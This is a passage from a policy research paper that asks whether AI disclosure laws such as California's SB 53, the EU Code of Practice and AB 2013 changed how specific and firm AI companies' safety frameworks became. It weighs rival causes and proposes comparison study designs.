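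Better models still make many errors when classifying specificity. When Calamai and colleagues reran the specificity test, a trained language model had an F1 score of 77.5 out of 100 and a simple method based on word frequencies scored 72.4, with margins of error of about five points each way. Random guessing scored 49. In *Climate-ModernBERT*, Yu, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of a model on climate text. These versions scored between 67 and 71.5 on specificity, but between 93 and 96 on detecting whether a paragraph is about climate. With errors that large, a small difference in measured specificity between two versions of a framework could easily come from the classifier.

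Some of the mistakes arise because the guidelines for the specificity labels don't explain how much detail is enough. Calamai and colleagues cite a paragraph about an investment strategy that uses "a series of proprietary 'red lines'" to exclude companies. The paragraph refers to definite rules but doesn't reveal them. Google DeepMind's threshold based on unpublished "reference scenarios" raises the same question. Coders of safety frameworks would need a rule for such cases, and the sensible one is to count only the details the reader can see.

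The unit of text matters too. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) used the same family of climate classifiers and cautioned that they work on paragraphs, so they cannot be applied directly to whole reports. Combining several measures into one score is riskier. *Leveraging Language Models to Detect Greenwashing* (2023) derived a formula from sentiment, specificity, commitment and legal hedging, but fitted it to only ten examples, far too few to show how much weight each measure should have.

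### Studies of AI safety documents

Few researchers have applied text analysis to AI safety documents, and the most careful work still relies on people reading them. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) classified what the framework does for each decision-maker on a scale from "allows" through "encourages" and "requests" to "demands". They compared its priorities with a list of 24 categories of AI risk and found that it "requests" evaluation of a small minority of them and "demands" evaluation of none.

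Their reading found a source of discretion that a count of hedged verbs would miss. OpenAI's leadership can make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". That sentence gives the chief executive more discretion than most sentences containing "may", even though it doesn't use the word.

The top of the scale is less useful. Coggins and colleagues reserve "demands" for requirements that nobody can work around, and point out that the framework is materially just a PDF file. Hardly any voluntary policy could meet that standard, so the scale can't distinguish OpenAI's firm promise to halt development at the Critical threshold from its much weaker commitments. They also coded OpenAI's removal of the "medium" label as encouraging the release of medium-risk models. "Allows" seems closer to the text, and another team of coders might well have chosen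 it.

Language models can produce such readings in minutes, but the results aren't measurements until someone has checked them against human coding. In November 2025 a personal website published an analysis of OpenAI's framework by Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a warning to treat the output as interpretation. The model ran at a temperature of 1.15, a setting that adds randomness, so a second run could have given different answers.

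SaferAI's hand scoring could provide the missing comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* contains 780 scores, one for each company on each criterion, with quotations and reasons. A researcher could give a model the quotations without the scores, ask it to reproduce the scores, and then publish its error rate. This would test whether the model can apply SaferAI's criteria, but not whether it can detect changes between versions of a framework.

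### Where the counts mislead

"May" is sometimes the most accurate word. OpenAI writes in its compliance framework that a safety incident "may be detected through various channels", and replacing "may" with "will" would make the sentence false. Badawi and Baker classify contingent statements like this as opinions because securities law generally treats them that way. Their approach suits a study of lawsuits, but in a study of safety promises it would penalise honest uncertainty. Coders should therefore count "may" against a document only where the company is describing its own future conduct.

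Numbers can be trivial or wrong. The same framework contains the phrase "27/7/365 incident response capabilities", presumably meaning 24/7. A program would count the typo as detail and give it as much weight as 2021, the baseline year in OpenAI's biological threshold. Coders can deal with this by asking whether changing the number would change what the company has to do.

Wording copied from a statute scores high on detail density but gives no information about the company. OpenAI's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion come from SB 53, and any developer could include them without doing any analysis. The copy is also incomplete, because SB 53 includes serious injuries and OpenAI's sentence mentions only "fatalities". It would be best to calculate detail density twice, with and without the copied passages.

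Companies can copy from texts other than the law. METR (2025) released its template for the EU Code into the public domain, so anyone may reuse its wording. An overlap test should therefore also check for wording from the Code, the template and other companies' frameworks.

Companies may also start wording their frameworks to score well on the measure. Bingler and colleagues cite research showing that companies adjust the wording of their reports when they expect algorithms to process them. If regulators or investors ranked frameworks by detail density, a company could add dates, standards and committee names without promising anything more. The checkable share would be harder to manipulate, because a company can raise it only by writing sentences that someone could prove false.

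## Other explanations for the changes

Coding a framework's text can show when a promise became weaker, but not why. The disclosure laws took effect while AI companies faced fiercer competition and new lawsuits, and while their models became far more capable. Each of these changes may be a confounder, meaning that it coincided with the laws and could have had the same effect on the documents.

Companies were already weakening their commitments before California's SB 53 took effect. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The share was 78% in versions published before SB 53 took effect and 72% in later ones. No second person coded the changes independently, and twelve revisions are too few to draw much from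 the six-point difference. Still, SB 53 is unlikely to be the main cause of the trend, because the trend was at least as strong before the law applied.

### Competition

Competition was already making companies secretive about their technology when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, before any disclosure law applied. Anthropic also cited competition in 2026 when it redacted METR's assessment of its automated research.

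Competition also discourages companies from promising to pause. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that any company that slows down loses ground to rivals that won't, even if nobody involved is negligent. By April 2025, before the EU duties began, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all added language about competitors' conduct to their frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms.

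System cards may have lost some of their best evidence because models were released faster. Anthropic published cards for new top models in June, September and November 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who led the company's 2026 policy rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the results of a well-resourced randomised trial were still pending more than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. A company that releases a model every two or three months can't easily run such a trial on each one. This may be why the September card included no comparison with a group that worked without the model.

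Competition is also a convenient excuse. GovAI largely accepted Anthropic's argument that it couldn't keep some promises alone, but pointed out that a company that believes this should push hard for rules that bind everyone. GovAI thought Anthropic hadn't pushed as hard as its own argument required. Competition is also a poor explanation for the material that companies added. For example, xAI gained no obvious advantage over its rivals by citing an AI management standard.

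### Thresholds within reach

A promise to stop at a threshold has little expected cost until a model gets close to it. Suppose a pause would cost a company $10 billion (an invented figure). If the company sees a 1% chance of having to pause, the promise has an expected cost of $100 million. At a 50% chance, the same promise has an expected cost of $5 billion. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far smaller than either amount.

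Anthropic was in roughly this position by early 2026. Karnofsky wrote that its leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Staff generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once it crossed them. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models severely enough to have a similar effect.

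He also described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls. A vague threshold makes such a declaration easier, so the same pressure could explain vaguer thresholds as well as weaker pause commitments. However, there is no comparable testimony from Google DeepMind, which removed the figures from its thresholds in September 2025.

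More capable models also give companies more to test. The Future of Life Institute called the first half of 2026 a turning point because Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working exploits, some for under $50 a run. These new capabilities would explain why Anthropic's system cards expanded their coverage of cyberattacks but not of chemical and biological weapons. One would not expect this difference from a general legal duty to disclose.

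In April 2026, Meta dropped its promise to stop and made its upper risk levels easier to reach. Models getting closer to the risk thresholds can explain the first change, but not the second.

### Security

Some details could help an attacker, which is why Anthropic withheld its list of weapons-related capabilities in 2024, before either disclosure law applied. Security might also explain why xAI deleted its list of the steps in developing a weapon where its filters block help, since the list showed attackers where the filters were. But the list had already been public for ten months, and xAI deleted it while rewriting the whole framework in regulatory language.

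Security is a much weaker reason for vague promises, because an attacker learns nothing useful from the name of the executive who approves a release or from a commitment to test every six months.

Security concerns can be hard to distinguish from legal caution, because SB 53 permits redactions for both public safety and trade secrets. The law firm ZwillGen expected developers' legal teams to assess which material to redact, and warned against redacting so much that the disclosure loses its value. A lawyer may therefore redact something at a security team's request, and readers will know the reason only if the company gives it.

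### Lessons from using the frameworks

Anthropic attributed its early revisions to "the lessons we've learned over the last year". The explanation is credible because the company admitted missing some of its own numerical requirements.

Karnofsky's account also helps explain the footnote that Anthropic changed eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. Some staff had thought the ASL-3 security standard required that even skilled employees with authorised access to the model weights be unable to steal them, while others thought it did not cover such insiders. Karnofsky considered the stricter goal unrealistic in the time available. The ambiguity had existed for months, but Anthropic had to resolve it once a model needed the safeguards, and it chose the easier reading.

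Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023. At the time, he assumed that companies "knew better than I did what was achievable" and would object to impossible requirements. He also expected them to revise their policies freely.

Learning can also explain why xAI and Google DeepMind abandoned flawed numbers in 2025, but not why they left some of them unreplaced.

### Politics

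President Trump's Executive Order 14179 revoked the previous administration's AI safety requirements in January 2025. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that this reduced external constraints on AI companies. The timing of the order fits OpenAI's looser framework of April 2025 better than the timing of SB 53 does. But Google DeepMind strengthened its framework in February 2025, so the change in federal policy did not affect every company in the same way.

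Defenders of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite disagree about how much politics mattered. Karnofsky wrote that the poor prospects for sufficient regulation were not new and had not prompted the rewrite. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another defender argued that the original plan had depended on turning company policies into regulation, and that the new version relied on transparency because this had become extremely unlikely. Politics may therefore explain the new policy's design better than its timing.

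Both were writing after California, New York and the EU had passed disclosure laws, but they found that regulation requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause was missing. The lack of stricter law may thus have contributed to weaker promises, which is almost the reverse of the theory that companies softened their texts because they feared enforcement.

Anthropic was also in a dispute with the federal government at the time. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Trump told agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The new policy came out the same month. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the dispute can't have started it.

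Federal concern about dangerous models returned that summer. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its June release, citing national security, and similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. Developers have good reason to document their cyber tests thoroughly if officials can stop their products, and this may have influenced the September system cards. It can't explain the fuller frameworks that Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already published in April and May.

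### Lawsuits and share offerings

Families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death claims against AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm. These suits give companies a reason to write more carefully about mental health, but they have little to do with thresholds for biological weapons.

Older laws can also affect how lawyers read a safety policy. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published by Transformer, noted that plaintiffs or defendants could use published policies in later lawsuits about whether a developer took reasonable care. A detailed policy helps a company's case if the company followed it and harms the case otherwise. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, warned that frameworks published under SB 53 may be subject to California's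 False Advertising Law. Some caution that looks like a response to SB 53 may therefore be a response to older laws.

Preparing to sell shares has instead made disclosure longer. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) dates Anthropic's confidential filing to 1 June 2026. When the prospectus became public in October, its risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic told investors that its models perform a growing part of its safety research, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline".

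Anthropic's IPO filing shows that penalties for false statements do not always make companies say less. Securities law also penalises companies for leaving out important risks, so a long list of warnings protects them. The State of AI, a news site, had predicted an awkward choice for Anthropic, because plaintiffs and short sellers could quote frank language in the filing. Anthropic was frank anyway, and even warned that its safety views could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

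Investors and the public need different information, though. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing said little about risks to everyone else. A warning that something may go wrong also doesn't commit the company to any action.

The offering may have influenced the August risk report, which came out after the confidential filing. Some participants in the LessWrong discussion suspected that financial interests also motivated the February policy. Companies prepare for share offerings long before they file, so the dates don't rule this out, but the critics offered no direct evidence.

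### Reputation

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the five largest developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little incentive to earn a high one. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing departments may ask for more documentation than ordinary users do.

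Reputation could help explain why companies with thin frameworks catch up while leaders add little. Meta fits this pattern, but xAI stopped answering the Future of Life Institute's survey and fell further behind.

Publishing details can also make it harder to weaken safeguards. Karnofsky recalled that when Anthropic staff discussed changing the filters described in the company's ASL-3 report, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

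But the prospect of criticism can also discourage detail. Karnofsky wrote that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had expected people to treat later revisions as dishonourable. This is the closest any insider comes to describing the chilling effect critics expect from SB 53, though he was concerned about a loss of reputation.

### What insiders and lawyers say about motives

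Companies explain their changes selectively. Zhu checked whether a reader could identify each change from the company's own account of the revision. Under the stricter of two standards, readers would have missed 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one. The motives companies state therefore overrepresent the changes that strengthened commitments. Zhu doesn't infer that companies hid anything on purpose, since the people who write changelogs may be most interested in what they added.

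Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed one such omission in April 2025. Although he welcomed the update overall, he wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models in its new framework, Fortune reported. He had left the company by that January, when he called the race towards artificial general intelligence a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). His account is good evidence that OpenAI loosened a promise before the laws applied, but he had already left and could not see the company's reasons.

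Karnofsky is a better source on motive. His admission that staff felt pressure to play down capabilities is believable because it embarrasses his employer. His view that the new policy is an improvement deserves less weight because he designed it. Mowshowitz also notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Karnofsky began pushing for the change around February 2025, about seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the law is unlikely to have prompted the change, though it could still have affected the final wording.

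Lawyers do not publicly advise developers to be vague. Kumayama and colleagues at the law firm Skadden list five steps for developers, from checking whether SB 53 covers them to updating employment policies, and none involves softening a framework. This is weak evidence, because firms publish such memos partly to attract clients and keep their advice to individual companies confidential. In the LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a participant responded to worries about the ban on false statements by saying that companies already had reasons to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. If so, lawyers may have been cutting passages about it well before 2025.

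### Causes that cancel out

Competition and security concerns mostly lead developers to remove detail, while more capable models and investors' demands lead them to add it. These effects can offset each other, so the average level of detail can stay the same even when the documents change a great deal. Zhu's counts for four revisions show how much the mix of added and removed detail can vary.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
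|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Across all twelve revisions, companies weakened, removed or moved 230 commitments, and strengthened or added 249. The difference between these totals, 19, understates how much changed, and it gives a lost promise to pause the same weight as a new promise to review a document every year. The Future of Life Institute's average framework grade barely changed between December 2025 and July 2026, possibly because similar gains and losses offset each other.

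The final table rates how well each rival cause explains five changes in the documents. "Strong" means that dates and documents support the explanation, "some" that it is plausible but has less direct support, and "little" that it explains the change poorly or not at all. No rival cause is rated "strong" for the new subjects in company frameworks, and several of those subjects match the lists in the EU Code and SB 53.

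| Cause | Weaker pause promises | Vaguer thresholds | More test results | More subjects in frameworks | Redactions and technical secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Strong | Some | Little | Little | Strong |
| More capable models | Strong | Some | Strong | Some | Some |
| Security | Little | Little | Little | Little | Strong |
| Learning | Some | Some | Some | Some | Little |
| Politics | Some | Little | Some | Little | Little |
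| Other lawsuits and share offerings | Little | Some | Some | Little | Some |
| Reputation | Little | Some | Some | Some | Little |

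## Comparisons that could isolate the effect of law

Researchers can estimate how the documents would have changed without the laws by using companies, dates or passages that the laws affected less. This is more direct than rating rival causes one by one, which relies heavily on judgement.

Comparing documents from before and after a law does not isolate the law's effect. Anthropic removed several numbers from its framework in October 2024, mostly for practical reasons. If it had made the same revision a year later, the change would have come ten weeks after the EU duties began and two weeks after SB 53 was signed, and many readers would have blamed the laws.

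| Design | Comparison | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Legal date | The same companies before and after | Other causes changed at the same time |
| Coverage | Companies under the law and companies outside it | Covered companies are larger and have more capable models |
| EU Code | Signatories and companies that refused | Companies chose whether to sign |
| Type of passage | Required and voluntary subjects in one company | The company can move text between documents |

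### Changes around a legal date

A researcher could measure the detail in each successive document and look for a jump at the date when a law took effect. This works best with many documents close to that date, but most companies have only one or two versions of their framework on either side, often months apart.

System cards come out more often, which makes it easier to date a change. Anthropic's card had no contact link or list of languages in May 2025 and had both in September 2026. If the last card of 2025 lacked them and the first of 2026 had them, competition would be a very poor explanation for the additions.

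SB 53 also makes it possible to test whether legal caution led companies to delete promises. Any promise still in a company's statutory framework on 1 January 2026 became enforceable, so a cautious company would be expected to delete its riskiest promises in the three months after the bill was signed. Among Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, only xAI revised an existing framework in those months, and it kept both of its numerical limits. This is evidence against a rush to delete promises, though Anthropic had less need to delete any because it wrote a separate compliance framework.

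### Covered and uncovered companies

Difference-in-differences is a standard way to allow for causes that affect everyone:

estimated effect = change in the covered group − change in the comparison group

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. If competition made every company's documents equally vaguer, subtracting one group's change from the other's would remove that effect.

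The Future of Life Institute's framework grades can illustrate the calculation. The table converts each letter grade to points and gives the underlying scores that the institute published in December 2025. For July 2026, it gives the range of scores that each letter could represent, assuming the institute rounds down to the nearest letter, as it did with all eight framework scores in December.

| Company | December letter, in points | December score | July letter, in points | Possible July score |
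|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.3 | 2.65 | 2.7 | 2.7–3.0 |
| OpenAI | 2.3 | 2.55 | 2.3 | 2.3–2.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.3 | 2.45 | 2.0 | 2.0–2.3 |
| Meta | 1.3 | 1.62 | 1.7 | 1.7–2.0 |
| xAI | 1.3 | 1.50 | 1.0 | 1.0–1.3 |
| **Mean, with frameworks** | **1.90** | **2.15** | **1.94** | **1.94–2.26** |
| Z.ai | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.7 | 0.7–1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.7–1.0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0–0.7 |
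| **Mean, without frameworks** | **0.23** | **0.66** | **0.47** | **0.47–0.90** |

Based on the letter grades, the five companies with frameworks gained 0.04 points and the three without gained 0.23, so the estimated effect of the laws is 0.04 − 0.23 = −0.19. If that estimate is right, the laws made frameworks worse by less than one step on the letter scale.

The estimate is almost useless. Rounding alone could change its sign, because the December scores and the July ranges allow any value from about −0.45 to +0.30. The comparison group's entire gain also comes from Alibaba Cloud, which moved from F to D-. The Future of Life Institute attributes that move to a dedicated safety team, although the company still had no published framework. Without Alibaba Cloud, the estimate becomes +0.04.

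Another check is how often a difference this large would appear if the companies were grouped at random. Of the 56 ways to choose three comparison companies from eight, exactly half produce a difference at least as far from zero as −0.19.

Even with more precise grades, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek would be a poor comparison group. They have no frameworks, so they have no thresholds to make vaguer and no promise to pause that they could withdraw. The disclosure laws may also cover them. Coverage depends partly on training compute, which Wan and colleagues list among the subjects companies disclose least about. They also have to follow Chinese rules on labelling AI content and reporting incidents, so they are not unregulated.

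The institute's panel changed between the editions, and the editions do not fall cleanly before and after the laws took effect. The "before" grades use evidence from as late as three months after the EU duties began, so they already include Google DeepMind's September revision. The "after" grades came too early to include xAI's removal of its numerical limits.

A better comparison group would be companies that have frameworks but fall below SB 53's thresholds. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks, and Brookings estimated that the act covers five to eight companies, so at least four should qualify. The comparison would still be imperfect, because smaller developers are usually further from dangerous capabilities and have less reason to drop a burdensome promise.

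### Choosing a starting date

A before-and-after comparison needs a baseline that the law hasn't already influenced. Such a baseline is hard to find here because companies expected the rules and helped to write them. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes a Commission vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, describing the Code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders".

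| Possible start | Reason to choose it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, deal on the EU AI Act | Companies knew that duties were coming | Almost no earlier frameworks exist |
| July 2025, EU Code published | Companies knew the final requirements | They had already seen drafts |
| September 2025, SB 53 signed | Companies knew their promises would become enforceable | The EU duties had already begun |
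| January 2026, SB 53 in force | California could impose penalties | Anthropic and xAI had already published documents for the act |
| August 2026, EU enforcement | The Commission could issue fines | Few later frameworks exist |

Starting the comparison too late usually makes the law's effect look too small. Suppose a law leads a company to add ten checkable sentences, six of them before the law takes effect. Comparing documents from before and after that date would show only the other four.

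Lawmakers also copied existing practice, which can make the law's effect look too large. Legislators may have listed a subject in SB 53 because companies were already writing about it. Comparing the detail on listed and unlisted subjects in 2026 would then credit the law with detail that predates it. Researchers can reduce this error by concentrating on listed subjects that earlier frameworks did not cover. For example, the incident response plan that OpenAI added in May 2026 is better evidence of legal influence than the biological threshold it copied from its older framework.

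### Signatories of the EU Code

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list.

Companies had different reasons for their choices. Meta's Joel Kaplan objected to "legal uncertainties" and to measures that go beyond the AI Act (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). xAI thought part of the Code promoted safety but called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach" (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines (*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025).

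These reasons bias the comparison. A company whose documents already meet most of the Code gives up little by signing, so signatories may look better even if signing changes nothing. Signatories may instead look worse if companies with weak documents sign to get gentler treatment. Bingler and colleagues' finding that supporters of a voluntary climate standard made vaguer commitments may reflect a similar bias. The investor campaign in the same study is the more useful comparison because companies didn't volunteer for it, although the investors didn't choose them at random. Nothing similar has happened with the EU Code.

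Meta is still subject to the AI Act despite refusing to sign the Code, so comparing it with signatories can at most show the effect of the Code compared with other ways of complying. Signing also doesn't guarantee a public document. Mistral signed, but the Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from it in 2026.

The comparison is more informative for a single subject. The Code requires signatories to address harmful manipulation, which SB 53 doesn't mention.

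| Company | Signed the safety chapter | Manipulation in its framework just before the Code | Manipulation in a later framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | No | Yes, September 2025 |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | Yes, by July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Yes | No, removed in April 2025 | Yes, May 2026 |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes, June 2026 |
| Meta | No | No | No, as of April 2026 |

One would expect this pattern if the Code had caused the additions. Competition and more capable models affected all five companies, so neither explains why only the signatories added this subject. The Future of Life Institute also found that Meta had expanded its testing but left out manipulation.

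Still, only Meta refused to sign. If one of the five companies was going to leave manipulation out for unrelated reasons, the chance that it would be Meta was one in five. Meta may also have refused partly because it didn't want to assess this risk. And the additions show only that coverage rose, since OpenAI wrote about manipulation without setting any tiers for it.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies can sign at any time. If Meta signed later, researchers could check whether it then added manipulation to its framework.

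### Required and voluntary subjects in one company

Comparing how one company writes about different topics avoids many of these problems, because the company's lawyers, competitors and models are the same for every passage. For example, OpenAI's compliance framework is firm about legal deadlines and looser elsewhere.

The comparison has to group passages by subject rather than by document. OpenAI's promise to halt development appears only in its voluntary framework. Comparing the two documents as wholes would therefore show firmer promises in the voluntary one, but this could be because OpenAI chose to put the promise there rather than because the law changed its wording.

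The bans on false and deceptive statements also apply to voluntary passages. If the bans led developers to write those passages more cautiously too, the difference between required and voluntary passages would understate the laws' total effect.

### California's training-data law

Another California disclosure law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) lists twelve items the summary must cover, such as the sources of the data, whether it includes personal information and when the company collected it. The law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that, unlike some other state AI laws, AB 2013 sets no specific penalty.

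The training-data disclosure law is a useful comparison with SB 53 because some companies had to publish documents under both laws from the same day. If fear of SB 53's penalties were the main cause of vague writing, these companies' training-data documents should be more exact than their SB 53 documents.

The companies' training data statements are mostly vague. OpenAI covers all twelve items in a short summary and Anthropic explains each one more fully, but Goodwin found that neither company identified a specific dataset. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's statement as similarly brief, although it covers products from Search to YouTube. Companies can evidently be vague even without the threat of SB 53's penalties.

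The two laws differ in other ways, though. Shen and colleagues describe how opponents of AB 2013 complained about trade secrets and unclear terms while it was still a bill. Legislators then reduced the duty from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and let companies give the number of data points as a range. The companies' vague summaries may therefore be what the law requires. Naming a dataset could also help a competitor or a copyright owner, but naming the executive who approves a release rarely would.

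xAI seems to have worried more about its data than about its safety promises. It sued to block AB 2013 shortly before the law took effect, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". In the same period it published a safety framework that it said complied with SB 53. A court refused to suspend AB 2013 in March because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). By July the case was before a federal appeals court, as the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) records.

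AB 2013 clearly led OpenAI and Anthropic to publish some documents, since both companies cite the relevant section of California's Civil Code in the titles. It provides much weaker evidence that law affects how detailed documents are. Anthropic wrote the fullest summary of the three companies, but it also had the highest-rated safety framework, and Wan and colleagues had found that it disclosed nearly everything OpenAI did and more. The extra detail in Anthropic's summary may therefore reflect differences between the companies that existed before the law.

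### The most feasible study

The best available study would combine the comparison of subjects with a fixed set of dates. It would cover every framework, compliance framework, system card and risk report from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and the frameworks of developers below SB 53's thresholds.

Researchers would first sort topics into those listed in the EU Code or SB 53 and those in neither. METR's template, which marks the origin of each passage, would help with this. For each topic, two coders who didn't know the documents' dates would then record whether the company covers it, the share of sentences an outsider could check, and the share of commitments that are hedged or conditional.

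The researchers would compare 2026 with a baseline period from October 2024 to June 2025, after Anthropic's first major rewrite and before the final EU Code. They would treat the second half of 2025 as a transition period. If the checkable share fell from 30% to 20% on listed subjects and from 30% to 25% on the others, the estimated effect of the laws would be −10 − (−5) = −5 percentage points.

| Hypothesis | Result that would count against it |
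|---|---|
| The laws made companies cautious and detail fell | In documents the state can enforce, the checkable share on listed subjects holds up at least as well as on other subjects |
| The laws increased detail | Listed subjects gain new headings but no more checkable sentences than other subjects |
| Detail moved between documents | Most specific statements deleted from frameworks have no replacement on the same subject elsewhere, or companies moved them just as often before July 2025 |

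Hundreds of coded sentences would still come from only a few companies, and a company's legal department can rewrite all of its sentences in the same week. The researchers should therefore publish each company's result separately and check whether the overall finding still holds when they leave any one company out. They also couldn't see the full texts that companies send to the AI Office, so the results would apply only to the detail in public documents.

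Researchers could plan such a test in advance using New York's RAISE Act. From 1 January 2027, the act requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects that SB 53 lists. If developers add checkable sentences on those subjects but not on others, the "in detail" requirement would be a likely cause. A researcher could archive and code the current frameworks now and publish the scoring rules before the new versions appear. Some companies may already have added detail in 2026 with New York in mind, so the coding should include every version published since Governor Hochul signed the amendments in March.
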